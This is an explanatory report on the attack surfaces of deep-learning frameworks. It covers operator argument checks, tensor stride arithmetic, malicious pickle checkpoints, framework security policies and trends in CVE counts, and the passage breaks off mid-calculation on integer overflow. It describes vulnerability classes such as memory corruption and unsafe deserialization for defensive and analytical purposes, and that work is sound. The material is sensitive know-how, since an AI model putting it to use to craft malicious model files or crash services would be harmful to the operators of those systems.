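# Attack surfaces of deep-learning frameworks: tensor operations, model files, data loaders and network interfaces

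## How a deep-learning framework works and where untrusted data enters

A deep-learning framework is a software library for building, training and running neural networks, which are long chains of numerical computations whose parameters are learned from example data. The most popular frameworks include PyTorch, TensorFlow and Keras, which is TensorFlow's default high-level interface. Developers mostly use these frameworks through Python, but much of each one is native code, meaning compiled code in faster languages such as C++. *A Comprehensive Study of Native Code Bugs in Python Applications* (Yang and Cai, 2026) puts the native share at 42% for PyTorch and 57% for TensorFlow.

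Deep-learning frameworks often process data from outside, such as a model that a stranger trained or a photo that a visitor uploaded to a website. A program's attack surface is the set of places where data an attacker controls can enter it. A framework has four main entry points: the arguments to tensor operations, model files, images and other data for training or prediction, and messages from other machines. The framework handles the data differently at each one, so a check that is essential at one entry point may not apply to the others.

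### From a line of Python to a kernel

A tensor is, roughly, an array of numbers, and an operator is one computation on tensors that a framework offers, such as an addition or a convolution (a small filter that slides over an image). PyTorch has over 3,500 built-in operators, counting variants, according to PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025). Each one looks like an ordinary function to a Python programmer. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traces one of them through the framework's layers: `logaddexp`, which computes log(e^x + e^y) for each pair of elements in two tensors. A typical call of this kind can involve more than 20 intermediate C++ functions.

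The call first reaches the native binding, the layer that passes Python calls and objects to compiled code. PyTorch's build process generates the binding functions from a configuration file of operator signatures. The binding function for `logaddexp` checks that each argument has the right type and converts the Python objects into their C++ counterparts. But the signature lists only two tensors and an optional output, without their shapes, so this layer doesn't reject tensors with incompatible shapes.

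The dispatcher then selects the compiled function to run. In *Let's talk about the PyTorch dispatcher*, the PyTorch developer ezyang (2020) explains that every operator has a table of function pointers (the addresses of compiled functions), with an entry for each dispatch key. Some keys represent devices, such as the CPU or CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPUs. Others represent features that work across devices, such as autograd, which records a computation so that its gradients can be calculated later in training. The dispatcher combines the keys of all the input tensors, adds or removes some according to the current settings, and calls the function listed under the highest-priority key. During training, this is usually the autograd function, which records the operation, masks its own key and dispatches the call again, this time to the device's function.

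The kernel, at the lowest level, is the compiled code that carries out the operator on a given device. In Red Hat's trace, the CPU and GPU paths are nearly identical until the last few calls, so one Python function can lead to several kernels. This matters for security because a check inside the CPU kernel does not run when the tensor is on a GPU, whereas a check in code that both paths share covers both devices.

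The registration guide's sample kernel, which computes absolute values, shows what such checks look like. The programmer writes them by hand at the top of the kernel. They require exactly two tensors (an input and an output), a float data type and matching sizes. A loop then runs over raw memory addresses, reading each element and writing its absolute value. The loop has no bounds check of its own, so if the programmer had forgotten to compare the sizes, it would run past the end of an output that was too small. This is memory corruption, which means reading or writing outside the memory a program was meant to use.

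### The tensor and its 48 bytes

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) defines a tensor by four properties: its data type, its number of dimensions, its shape (the size of each dimension) and its elements. A float32 tensor of shape (3, 4) has two dimensions and 3 × 4 = 12 elements. Each element takes 4 bytes, so the elements fill 48 bytes. With the one-byte integer type int8, the same shape needs only 12 bytes, while a float32 tensor of shape (3, 4, 2) needs 96. Changing one field in a tensor's description can therefore change how much memory later steps have to read.

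A tensor's description is also stored separately from its elements. PyTorch's *Tensor Attributes* (2026) explains that an ordinary tensor is a view of a separate block of data, its storage, and that a list of strides gives the jump from one element to the next along each dimension. In the usual row-by-row layout, the 3 by 4 tensor has strides (4, 1). Counting from zero, the element in row i and column j is at position 4i + j, so the last element, in row 2 and column 3, is at position 11 and takes up bytes 44 to 47. PyTorch transposes the tensor by changing the strides to (1, 4) and the shape to (4, 3), without moving any data.

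This is efficient, and it means that memory safety comes down to arithmetic on a handful of integers. Suppose the storage holds N elements, the view starts at position o, and dimension k has size n_k and stride s_k. A tensor with at least one element and no negative strides stays inside its storage exactly when

o + Σ (n_k − 1) · s_k ≤ N − 1.

In the example, the left side is 0 + 2·4 + 3·1 = 11 and the right side is also 11, so the tensor just fits. With shape (3, 5) and strides (5, 1) over the same 48 bytes, the left side would be 14, and a kernel that went through every element would run 12 bytes past the end. Some code has to make this check whenever the values come from outside, but it isn't always the function that creates the view. PyTorch's registration guide lists an internal version of reshape that creates a view "without safety checks", so its caller must supply valid values.

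### What a stored model may contain

The largest part of a stored model is usually its weights, the tensors of parameters that training produced. A checkpoint is a file that stores the weights, sometimes with other objects. To run the model, a program also needs the architecture, which defines which operators run, in what order and with what settings. To resume training, it needs the training configuration as well. An image classifier also needs preprocessing code that resizes and crops images and scales pixel values as was done in training. This preprocessing may be in a separate script, or inside the saved model if the developers built it from the framework's own operators.

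A stored model may also contain code. Keras, for example, has a Lambda layer that wraps an arbitrary Python expression, and a model file with such a layer may contain compiled Python code.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies model formats in two ways. The first is whether a format is self-contained, meaning that it stores enough to restore the whole model, or needs the user to supply the architecture. The second is whether it is code-based, storing instructions for rebuilding the model, or data-based, describing the model in a fixed schema. TensorFlow's SavedModel, a directory containing a graph of operators, the weights and some optional files, is self-contained. So is the current Keras format, a ZIP archive built around a JSON configuration file. The Keras format is data-based, but adding a Lambda layer makes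 it a hybrid of code and data.

Deserialization means rebuilding objects in memory from stored or transmitted bytes. PyTorch's usual checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, whose files contain instructions for doing this. The `weights_only` flag determines whether the loader follows those instructions freely or accepts little beyond tensors and simple values. The file is a pickle in both cases, so what it can do when loaded depends on the loader as well as the format.

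### One image service and its four entry points

PyTorch's *Deploying with Flask* (2020) uses Flask, a lightweight web server in Python, to build a small web service that takes a photo and returns one of 1,000 labels, such as "Egyptian cat". The program fits on a page or two, and outside data enters it in several places.

The first untrusted data enters at startup, when the script loads DenseNet, an image classifier, with downloaded weights that somebody else trained. The architecture comes from torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, so only the weights arrive as a file. A developer who instead used a self-contained model from a model hub (a site such as Hugging Face, where people share and download models) would also get the architecture, and perhaps code, from a stranger. The script loads the model before the first visitor arrives, and it does so with the service's privileges.

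Then a visitor uploads a photo. The script passes the file to Pillow, a third-party image library, which must parse whatever bytes the file contains. The script resizes the resulting image, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels, converts it to a tensor with three color channels, scales the values and adds a batch dimension. The model receives a float32 tensor of shape (1, 3, 224, 224), which has 150,528 elements and takes up 602,112 bytes. Photos in a training set go through much the same steps, but there are far more of them and usually nobody checks them individually.

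In *Deploying PyTorch in Python via a REST API with Flask*, a longer version of the same tutorial, Sajjanshetty warns that a file of another type will break the server because the code does not handle errors. A denial of service is an attack that makes a program crash, hang or run out of memory so that others cannot use it.

The third entry point is the arguments that reach an operator. A missing check on these arguments can be harmless in one application and serious in another, depending on who controls them. The visitor chooses the pixel values, but the script sets the tensor's shape and data type before it reaches the model, so the visitor cannot exploit an operator flaw that requires an unusual shape. Whoever wrote the model file may be able to, because the architecture sets the filter sizes and strides of every convolution. A client certainly can if the service accepts tensors or operator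 settings directly.

The web request that carries the photo is almost the only message from another machine in the tutorial. Such messages matter more when training or prediction runs on several computers, which exchange tensors, objects and commands. PyTorch's own distributed features have no authorization or encryption and are intended only for internal networks under its *Security Policy*.

### How this differs from ordinary software

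A pickle checkpoint is a set of instructions, and loading it without restrictions can give its author arbitrary code execution, the ability to run code of their choice with the victim's privileges. The attack needs no flaw in the program that reads the file, unlike an attack through a file that the program treats only as data. Digregorio and colleagues class such code execution as possible by design for unrestricted loading in PyTorch, for Keras with its "safe mode" off, and for TensorFlow's SavedModel. People who would never run a stranger's program may well open a file of "weights", since the name suggests that it contains only data.

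Validating tensors is also harder than validating a web form, where a date or a postcode can be checked by itself. TensorFlow's two-dimensional convolution, which Qin and colleagues use as an example, needs a four-dimensional input with one of six data types and a four-dimensional filter whose shape is compatible with the input's. Two tensors that are each valid alone can therefore be invalid together. The type checks in the binding can't cover every such condition, so someone has to write the remaining checks for each operator.

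Python's memory safety does not extend to the compiled code it calls. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Software Memory Safety* lists Python among the memory-safe languages, and pure Python is memory-safe in that an index beyond the end of a list raises an error that the program can catch. *Unsafe Impedance* (2024) explains that this guarantee does not cover libraries loaded through ctypes, one of Python's tools for loading compiled libraries. Such a library works in the interpreter's own memory space, so it is no safer than it would be in a program without Python.

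*Real-World Fault Detection for C-Extended Python Projects with Automated Unit Test Generation* (Berg, Krodinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the scientific library SciPy. The developers of one function had switched off bounds checks for speed, and the function did not validate its first argument. A bad argument therefore crashed the whole interpreter, where ordinary Python would have raised an error. No Python error handler can catch such a crash, so the advice to Sajjanshetty's readers to add one does not help here. Across 1,648 modules from 21 popular libraries, automatically generated tests found 213 distinct causes of crashes, and 32 of the underlying faults were new. These are mainly reliability faults. As with the photo service, whether one is also a security problem depends on whether an attacker can influence the argument.

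Yang and Cai studied 216 bugs in the native code of Python projects and found that crashes and unexpected exits were the most common symptom, at 32.4%. Memory-safety problems caused about three quarters of those. Developers fixed roughly a fifth of all the bugs by adding bounds checks or input validation. The study covers Python projects with C code, so the proportions may differ for frameworks written largely in C++, but the sample kernel's checks guard against the same kind of mistake.

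Much of the parsing happens in third-party libraries such as Pillow, so a developer can keep PyTorch up to date and still run an old decoder. *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported flaws in the image and audio packages that several frameworks depend on.

### Finding flaws and recording them

Memory corruption is often harder to notice than a crash, because a kernel can read adjacent memory or overwrite a few bytes and still return a plausible tensor. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 bugs in the operators of PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them silent memory errors.

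Testers therefore use sanitizers, tools that add checks to a program as it compiles and report errors while it runs. Clang's *AddressSanitizer* detects when a program accesses memory outside an allocated block or uses memory it has already released. It typically makes the program about twice as slow, which is acceptable in testing but hard to justify in a production service.

A sanitizer can report only on code that runs, so testers often pair it with fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing, which Qin and colleagues apply to frameworks, keeps a queue of byte strings, mutates them, and adds the mutated strings that reach a new branch of the code to the queue. A small program, called the fuzz target or harness, turns each byte string into a call to the code under test. For the 3 by 4 tensor, the harness would have to get a data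 type and a shape from those bytes before it could fill in the 48 bytes of elements.

A disclosed vulnerability may receive a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue that has one record per vulnerability, as the CVE Program's *About CVE* describes. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a flaw in the restricted loader that PyTorch uses for `weights_only`, which is supposed to permit only listed classes and functions during deserialization. Before version 2.10.0, a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory in that loader and potentially execute arbitrary code. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assessed the flaw in January 2026 and recorded no exploitation, but rated the technical impact as total.

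## What counts as a vulnerability, and what the records show

A missing check is a vulnerability only if it lets an attacker do something that the framework's developers meant to prevent. The developers therefore have to draw a trust boundary between the data they promise to handle safely and the data that users must vouch for. TensorFlow and PyTorch both publish theirs in a security policy that comes with the source code. Where the developers draw the boundary determines which reports they treat as security problems, so it affects how many CVEs each framework accumulates.

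### Models as programs

Both policies treat models as programs. TensorFlow's *Using TensorFlow Securely* states that "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". According to an earlier version of that policy, a running graph may read and write files, communicate over the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. An untrusted SavedModel can therefore do harm through operators that work as intended. The developers advise users to run such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

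A checkpoint for a graph that the user wrote is less clear-cut, because the stranger supplies only values, which can still be dangerous depending on what the graph does with them. The current policy gives the example of a model that stores a string and uses it to build a file path, so whoever supplies the checkpoint chooses which file the program touches. The earlier policy describes a graph with one harmless branch and one unsafe branch, where a stored variable decides which one runs.

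Flaws in operators have to pass a stricter test. Under TensorFlow's current policy, memory corruption in an operator is a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". Visitors to the photo service from the previous section control only the pixel values, so an operator flaw that needs an unusual tensor shape would fail this test. If certain pixel values could corrupt memory, a visitor could reach the flaw, but the reporter would still have to show that an attacker could exploit it. TensorFlow asks for an exploit against one of the models published by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and for an attack scenario that explains who gains what.

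On the same premise, the developers tolerate some missing checks. In eager mode, TensorFlow's default, each operation runs as soon as Python reaches it, and TensorFlow skips the functions that infer tensor shapes and any checks inside them. The developers rate the security impact as low because an attacker would need to control the model and could then run code anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to a service that passes a client's shapes or settings to an operator, since the client would control the arguments but not the model. However, the developers recommend against serving models in eager mode.

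TensorFlow's developers do not count several other problems as vulnerabilities. One is a model exhausting a shared server's resources, since administrators can limit request rates or restart the server. Administrators are also responsible for isolating customers from each other on a shared server. The developers also consider only a short list of input file formats safe for untrusted data.

PyTorch's security policy for version 1.13.1, *Reporting Security Issues*, only explained how to report a flaw. By version 2.6, PyTorch had added guidance on untrusted models, untrusted inputs, private data and distributed training, and warned that none of these topics count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. Read literally, this exclusion is very wide, since "untrusted inputs" could include everything a visitor sends to a service.

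But in the same guidance, the developers say that loading a checkpoint with `weights_only` is secure to their knowledge, although they warn that it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors, a format designed for storing tensors. Others rely on that assurance. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates a memory corruption flaw in this restricted loader 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Alexander Lent, a commenter in Red Hat's bug tracker, argued that any vulnerability in `weights_only` loading is a real security issue because the function is "supposed to be" safe.

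TensorFlow's developers offer no comparable assurance. Their current policy discourages using untrusted checkpoints, and problems that arise only in discouraged uses do not count as vulnerabilities. Memory corruption caused by a malicious weights file can therefore count as a vulnerability in one framework but not in the other.

### How TensorFlow narrowed its definition

TensorFlow's policy used to define vulnerabilities much more broadly. Its general rule covered any bug that made the framework access memory it did not own or terminate uncleanly. For example, a file-writing operator that wrote a file was behaving as intended, but a matrix multiplication that allowed arbitrary code execution was a vulnerability. A graph that needed more memory than the machine had was also acceptable, provided that TensorFlow stopped cleanly with an error.

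TensorFlow's source code still contained the earlier policy in November 2019, and the narrower wording was in place by May 2024. The table compares how the policies would classify four situations.

| Situation | TensorFlow, earlier policy | TensorFlow, current policy | PyTorch 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's model writes a file with an ordinary operator | No | No | No |
| A stranger's model corrupts memory in an operator | Yes | No | No |
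| Outside input corrupts memory through a benign production model | Yes | Yes, if exploitable | Unclear |
| A stranger's file of weights corrupts memory in the loader | Yes | No | Yes in practice, for `weights_only` |

The definition changed most in the second row, and there is a good argument for the change. Someone who can supply a malicious graph can already run code through ordinary operators, so a memory error in one of them adds little to what that person can do. Fixing the error would not protect users who run strangers' models outside a sandbox. Reports also take time to assess. According to the earlier policy, the security team was small, and its response speed depended on its size and the number of reports. An attack scenario from the reporter saves the team some of the work of assessing the report.

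The argument is weaker when an attacker controls only the input to somebody else's model. CVE-2023-25661, described in stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library*, is a flaw in a three-dimensional transposed convolution, a layer that enlarges its input. Invalid input makes a check fail, which crashes the process. According to the description, the layer is very common and models containing it may run as cloud services, where an attacker would only need to be able to provide input to that call. TensorFlow fixed the flaw in version 2.11.1. It is unclear whether the current policy would count it as a vulnerability, since it causes a crash without corrupting memory.

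Asking for an exploit against one of Alphabet's models may also exclude operator flaws that are reachable only in other companies' private models, which neither TensorFlow's developers nor outside researchers can inspect. Proving that memory corruption is exploitable also takes far more work than finding the missing check.

CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, raises the more basic objection that many developers may not understand what "models are programs" implies. The number of people who build AI systems and share trained models through hubs has grown quickly, and a warning in a policy protects only those who know about it. Even a sandbox gives incomplete protection, and PyTorch's developers tell users not to give sensitive data to an untrusted model inside one. The narrow rule seems reasonable for malicious models but too strict for operator arguments, because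 the framework's developers never see the applications that determine whether an outsider can influence those arguments.

### TensorFlow's rise and fall in the CVE catalogue

TensorFlow's yearly CVE count rose from 35 in 2020 to 201 in 2021, then fell to 164 in 2022, 22 in 2023 and one in 2024, with two in 2025, according to stack.watch. TensorFlow's own list of advisories shows the same pattern, with advisories numbered up to 200 for 2021, 170 for 2022 and 20 for 2023.

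A small number of people found many of the vulnerabilities behind the high counts. In TensorFlow's list, 36 of the 170 advisories for 2022 credit Neophytos Christou of Brown University, and TensorFlow's own developers found another 39. Of the 20 advisories for 2023, 15 credit researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360. One person's research can account for about a fifth of a year's total, and the total can fall when that person moves on, even if the code is no safer.

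The wide definition also covered many bugs that only crash the process. About a third of the 2022 titles describe a failed CHECK, an assertion in TensorFlow's C++ code that stops the process when a condition is false. Stopping can prevent memory corruption, but it also ends any other requests that a server is handling. The earlier policy counted this as an unclean termination, and therefore as a vulnerability.

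The cause of the later fall in numbers is harder to establish. The count fell abruptly, but it should have declined gradually if researchers had been running out of bugs. Of the 22 records that stack.watch lists for 2023, 21 date from 25 to 27 March. The other, from November, concerns Java code that unpacks saved models. The only record for 2024 has a 2023 identifier and describes an operator crash. Of the two from 2025, one is in TensorFlow Serving, a separate program for running models on a server, and the other concerns random output from a compiled embedding layer.

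Bug reports did not stop at the same time. The *tensorflow / tensorflow* page on huntr, a site that pays for vulnerability reports, lists a null-pointer error and a floating-point exception in two operators. Both reports are dated 31 March 2023 and marked "not applicable", although TensorFlow had published advisories for the same kinds of error that month. Similar reports from early 2024 are marked "informative". *GPU-Fuzz* found operator bugs in TensorFlow and two other frameworks in 2026.

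All this suggests that a change in how people classified reports explains much of the drop from 164 to one. The evidence doesn't prove that the new policy caused the drop, since the exact date of the change is uncertain and huntr may apply its own rules about which reports deserve a reward. The drop doesn't show that TensorFlow's operators became safer by the same proportion.

### A disputed crash in PyTorch

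A project's policy does not control what enters the CVE catalogue. *CVE-2025-2953 Detail*, a page in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a denial of service in PyTorch 2.6.0 through `torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d`, a pooling operator that keeps only the largest value in each small window of its input. The attacker needs local access. Somebody who can already run PyTorch code on a machine gains little from crashing it, and PyTorch's developers expect users to treat a stranger's model as code. The flaw could matter in a service that lets clients choose the operator's arguments, but the record does not describe such a service.

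The record for CVE-2025-2953 came from VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE identifiers. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2953 (GCVE-0-2025-2953)* (2025), it appeared on 30 March 2025 and last changed on 22 April. It has the label "disputed", links to PyTorch's policy on untrusted models and includes a note that the vulnerability's existence is in doubt. A disputed record keeps its CVE number, so vulnerability counts include it unless they exclude disputed records.

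Catalogues disagree on how serious the flaw is. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2953* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives 3.3 (low) under version 3 and 4.8 under version 4. OSV's *CVE-2025-2953* gives 5.5 (medium) under version 3. The version 3 scores differ because INCIBE's is based on the crash having a low impact on availability, and OSV's on it having a high impact.

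The record has also created work for others. ManageEngine's *CVE-2025-2953* lists 2.7.1-rc1 as the fixed version. In January 2026, more than nine months after publication, Chainguard's *CGA-42h9-pcw6-77f2* (2025) still listed the software distributor's PyTorch 2.6 package as awaiting a fix from PyTorch. GitLab's *PyTorch* includes a similar record for the same version, an initialization flaw in the quantized sigmoid operator that is difficult to exploit and requires local access.

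### What people report in the software around the frameworks

Most applications use a framework through other software, such as a training tool or a model server, and that software has its own vulnerabilities. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied flaws disclosed since January 2024 in AI infrastructure, which they define as reusable software for building and operating AI systems. This includes tools for training and serving models, and frameworks for agents (systems in which a model uses other programs to carry out tasks).

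The researchers gathered reports from public vulnerability databases, vendors' write-ups and huntr. They merged duplicates by hand and removed records that did not concern AI infrastructure, which left 597 records of 251 distinct vulnerabilities in 18 projects. Each vulnerability thus had more than two records on average, so anyone who simply added up the databases would have more than doubled the total. For 232 of the vulnerabilities, there was enough public detail to show what triggers the flaw. The researchers grouped these by the function of the affected code and the type of flaw. Four of the strongest patterns across projects were:

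| Pattern | Vulnerabilities | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a model server's resources | 16 | 4 |
| Access-control bypasses | 13 | 4 |
| Servers that fetch a web address chosen by the attacker | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization when loading a model | 9 | 5 |

These four patterns cover 49 vulnerabilities, or about a fifth of the 232. None of the patterns is a missing shape check in a kernel, but the study mostly looks at a different layer of software, so it isn't evidence that such flaws are rare. Of the 688 code repositories surveyed, 373 were for coordinating agents and only 21 were platforms or training tools. Programs that answer network requests are naturally prone to resource exhaustion and access control problems.

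The deserialization cases show that a trust boundary can determine which project a CVE is assigned to. LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting language models, let users supply the path to an adapter (a set of extra model weights) and passed the file to PyTorch's loader without a safe setting. A malicious file could then run code on the server. PyTorch's developers warn users never to load untrusted checkpoints this way, so the CVE counts toward LLaMA-Factory's total, not PyTorch's. Dong and colleagues found the same mistake in ms-swift, a similar tool that passes the path through a system command before it reaches the loader.

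A system of AI agents found this second case by taking a known vulnerability and searching related projects for variants of it. The system found more than 20 new vulnerabilities. At publication, developers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had received CVEs. A count of CVEs therefore lags behind what people have found, and it can jump whenever somebody searches more thoroughly.

### Why counts cannot rank the risks

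stack.watch's *Pytorch Linux Foundation Pytorch* lists one PyTorch vulnerability for 2022, the year in which the same site counts 164 for TensorFlow. By 2025 the order had reversed, with nine for PyTorch and two for TensorFlow. Both frameworks have large amounts of native code whose developers write many of the checks by hand, so it is hard to believe that their relative safety changed so much in three years. Differences in policy, and in who was looking for bugs, are a more plausible explanation.

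A repeated mistake may count as one vulnerability or many, depending on how people report it. In 2022, TensorFlow issued a single advisory for integer overflows in most of its component-wise operators for sparse tensors, but separate advisories for crashes in several quantized operators, including addition and average pooling. Dong and colleagues found more than 17 variants of one database flaw in different modules of the llama_index project, and at least two of those variants have their own CVEs.

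A single count also combines flaws with very different consequences. stack.watch's *Pytorch Pytorch* includes a September 2025 record for a distance function that returned incorrect results. Debian's security tracker lists that record alongside CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint run code despite `weights_only`, and each adds one to the total. In stack.watch's list, the number of PyTorch records rose from four for 2024 to nine for 2025, while their average severity fell from 9.8 to 5.13.

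Weighting each flaw by its severity score would help only a little, because the score depends on what the scorer assumes about the attacker. TensorFlow's AvgPoolGrad, which computes gradients for average pooling, could crash because it did not check that its window size and stride were positive. stack.watch gives that flaw a score of 7.5, while PyTorch's pooling crash has a score of 3.3 or 5.5. Under version 3 of the scoring system, a flaw that affects only availability can reach 7.5 only if the scorer assumes an attack over a network. Two crashes in similar operators can therefore fall in different severity bands even if they do the same damage.

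A flaw with a lower score can also matter more to a particular application than one with a higher score. CVE-2022-41894, which has a score of 8.1, is a buffer overflow in TensorFlow Lite, TensorFlow's version for small devices. It happens only if the attacker supplies a specially built model and the program uses one particular version of the kernel. CVE-2023-25667, which has a score of 7.5, is an integer overflow in the calculation of a recording's total size. The second flaw matters more to a service that runs only its own model but accepts recordings from the public.

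Confirmed attacks would be better evidence than any of these counts, but the catalogues record few. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* lists 432 TensorFlow records since 2019, 260 of them with a public exploit, but none appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. A public exploit may be only a short script that reproduces a crash. Attacks may still have gone unnoticed or unreported, and CISA's catalogue doesn't cover malicious models that work without exploiting a flaw.

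## Tensor operations and the native code beneath them

In the years when TensorFlow had high CVE counts, most of the CVEs involved memory safety. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 280 TensorFlow CVEs related to memory safety in 2021 and 2022. Typically, a kernel relies on some property of its arguments, such as two tensors having the same length, and no code checks that property before the kernel starts reading memory.

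### Which layer makes which check

PyTorch's EmbeddingBag operator illustrates how developers divide checks between layers. It looks up rows in a table of learned vectors and adds or averages them in groups. A one-dimensional input lists the row numbers for all the groups, and a second tensor, the offsets, gives the position where each group starts. With six row numbers and offsets of 0 and 4, the first group has four rows and the second has two. A two-dimensional input needs no offsets because each of its rows is already a group.

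A call to an operator like this passes through several layers, and each can check different things:

| Layer | What it usually checks | Why that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Python function | Documented rules, such as how many dimensions an input may have | A program can call the binding directly |
| Native binding | Whether each argument is a tensor, a number or a list | It ignores shapes |
| Shape-inference function (TensorFlow) | Whether the shapes fit together | It doesn't run in eager mode, and it rarely has the element values |
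| Kernel | Anything, including element values | Each device may have its own kernel |

*Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how PyTorch's Python interface defined the number of dimensions that EmbeddingBag's input and offsets should have, but the C++ code did not enforce it. An inconsistent pair of tensors could therefore reach code written for consistent ones. The remedy is to check the dimensions explicitly in C++.

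Repeating the Python function's checks in native code is worthwhile because a program can easily bypass that function and its checks. Christou and colleagues point out that some of these Python functions add their own checks while others are thin wrappers, and that the bindings underneath are also public. TensorFlow exposes these bindings as `tf.raw_ops`, a name that appears in many of its advisories.

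Checks needed for memory safety therefore belong in the kernel, or in native code that every call to the kernel passes through. TensorFlow's guide to writing operators, republished by HackerNoon, gives the example of an operator that accepts only one-dimensional tensors. Its kernel begins with `OP_REQUIRES`, a macro that returns an error if a condition is false, whereas a failed `CHECK` kills the process.

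### The checks that eager mode skips

In graph mode, TensorFlow builds a graph of the whole computation before running it, perhaps many times. While building the graph, it calls each operator's shape-inference function, which works out the shape of the output from the shapes of the inputs. If a program tries to multiply a 3 by 4 matrix by a 5 by 2 matrix, this function can reject the pair before any data arrives, because 4 and 5 don't match.

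TensorFlow skips shape inference in eager mode because there is no graph to plan and the kernel determines the output's shape as it runs. TensorFlow's developers list this among the differences that make eager mode easier to debug. Any check that exists only in the shape-inference function does not run in eager mode.

Graph mode also prevented some invalid arguments that the code did not explicitly check for. Several TensorFlow operators take a resource handle, a reference to an object that TensorFlow keeps between calls, such as a lookup table. According to GitLab's *CVE-2022-29207* (2022), programs could not pass these operators an invalid handle in graph mode, and the vulnerability arose with the move to eager mode. An empty handle made the native code use a null pointer, an address that refers to nothing. TensorFlow fixed this in version 2.9.0 and in three older release lines.

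Fixes can also miss the eager path. TensorFlow's developers had already fixed a crash in TensorListScatter that occurred when an argument meant to be a single value had dimensions. GitLab's *GMS-2022-7001* (2022) records another instance of the same crash in eager mode, which the developers had to fix separately.

Running the shape-inference functions everywhere wouldn't solve the problem, because they can't check values that are unknown until the graph runs. These can include a dimension, such as the number of images in a batch, or a row number in the input, which might exceed the number of rows in the table.

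### Root causes in 376 vulnerabilities

Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of these flaws in *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*. They studied 376 vulnerability records, 278 from TensorFlow and 98 from PyTorch, to decide what their fuzzer, Orion, should try. They identified 33 root causes and grouped them by the kind of argument that exposes the flaw. The table combines some of their smaller groups.

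| What the code failed to handle | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme, empty or invalid values inside a tensor | 37 | 70 |
| Tensors whose shapes don't match | 15 | 70 |
| Extreme or invalid values in a list | 10 | 37 |
| Extreme or invalid single numbers | 19 | 22 |
| A single value where the operator needs an array, or the reverse | 2 | 30 |
| A list or dimension number that doesn't fit the tensor or another list | 2 | 27 |
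| Wrong data type | 6 | 8 |
| Invalid strings or true/false settings | 1 | 10 |
| Extreme sizes in a tensor's shape | 6 | 4 |

The TensorFlow records are security advisories. The researchers found the PyTorch records by searching its public bug reports for terms that included "wrong result" and "slow", then filtering the results by hand, so some may be ordinary bugs. In both frameworks, though, mismatched shapes and extreme tensor values account for more than half of the records.

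**Shape and rank.** The sample kernel in the first section guards against the simplest shape flaw. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2021081250* describes one such flaw, an out-of-bounds read in TensorFlow's element-by-element operators, which could receive two tensors with different numbers of elements. A tensor's rank, or number of dimensions, causes similar problems. The TensorSummaryV2 kernel read one input as a single value without checking that it was one, according to Miggo's *CVE 2022 29193*, and the fix added an `OP_REQUIRES` check.

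Sparse tensors are particularly prone to mismatches because each one consists of several ordinary tensors. A sparse tensor stores only its nonzero elements. A 3 by 4 matrix with two such elements needs a 2 by 2 tensor of positions, a tensor of two values and a tensor of two numbers that gives the matrix's shape. The number of values must match the number of positions, and each position needs as many coordinates as the shape has dimensions. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues take their main example from an operator that added a sparse tensor to a dense one without checking these relationships.

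An empty tensor, which has a dimension of size zero, is legal. Because it has no elements, its data pointer may be null, and a kernel that reads the first element without checking will crash. TensorFlow's SparseAdd had both this flaw and the mismatch flaw. Its incomplete validation could lead to null pointers or writes outside the allocated memory (GCVE, 2021). A kernel may also divide by the zero size.

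**Data types.** Wrong data types account for only 14 of the 376 records, probably because frameworks check types systematically. An operator's registration can list the types the operator accepts, so its author doesn't need to write a separate check. A mismatch that does get through can be serious. For example, a 3 by 4 float32 tensor occupies 48 bytes, but a kernel that treats its elements as 8-byte numbers reads 96 bytes, going 48 bytes past the end of the tensor.

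**Indices.** An index determines where the code reads or writes, so its value needs checking as well as the shape of the tensor that holds it. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2021110532* describes a flaw in Transpose, an operator that takes a list giving the new order of a tensor's dimensions. Negative entries in that list could cause a buffer overflow. The flaw was in the operator's shape-inference function, whose purpose was partly to validate arguments, so the attack surface included validation code.

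Orion also tested functions meant for TensorFlow's own developers, which have little documentation and which earlier fuzzers mostly ignored. In TensorFlow 2.13.0, the framework's developers confirmed 28 of the flaws that Orion found in these functions and 21 of those it found in functions meant for users. The researchers covered 2,824 developer functions and 1,213 user functions, which gives about 1.0 confirmed flaw per 100 developer functions and 1.7 per 100 user functions. These rates are approximate because the researchers counted the functions in an older version. It is unclear how often outside data reaches the developer functions, although Shiri Harzevili and colleagues argue that an attacker could reach some of them through user functions that depend on them.

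### How a large tensor can appear to be empty

Integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the type that stores it. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295 (2^32 − 1). If a calculation gives a larger result, the computer keeps only the remainder after division by 2^32.

Take a tensor of shape (65,536, 65,536). Since 65,536 is 2^16, the number of elements is

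2^16 × 2^16 = 2^32 = 4,294,967,296,

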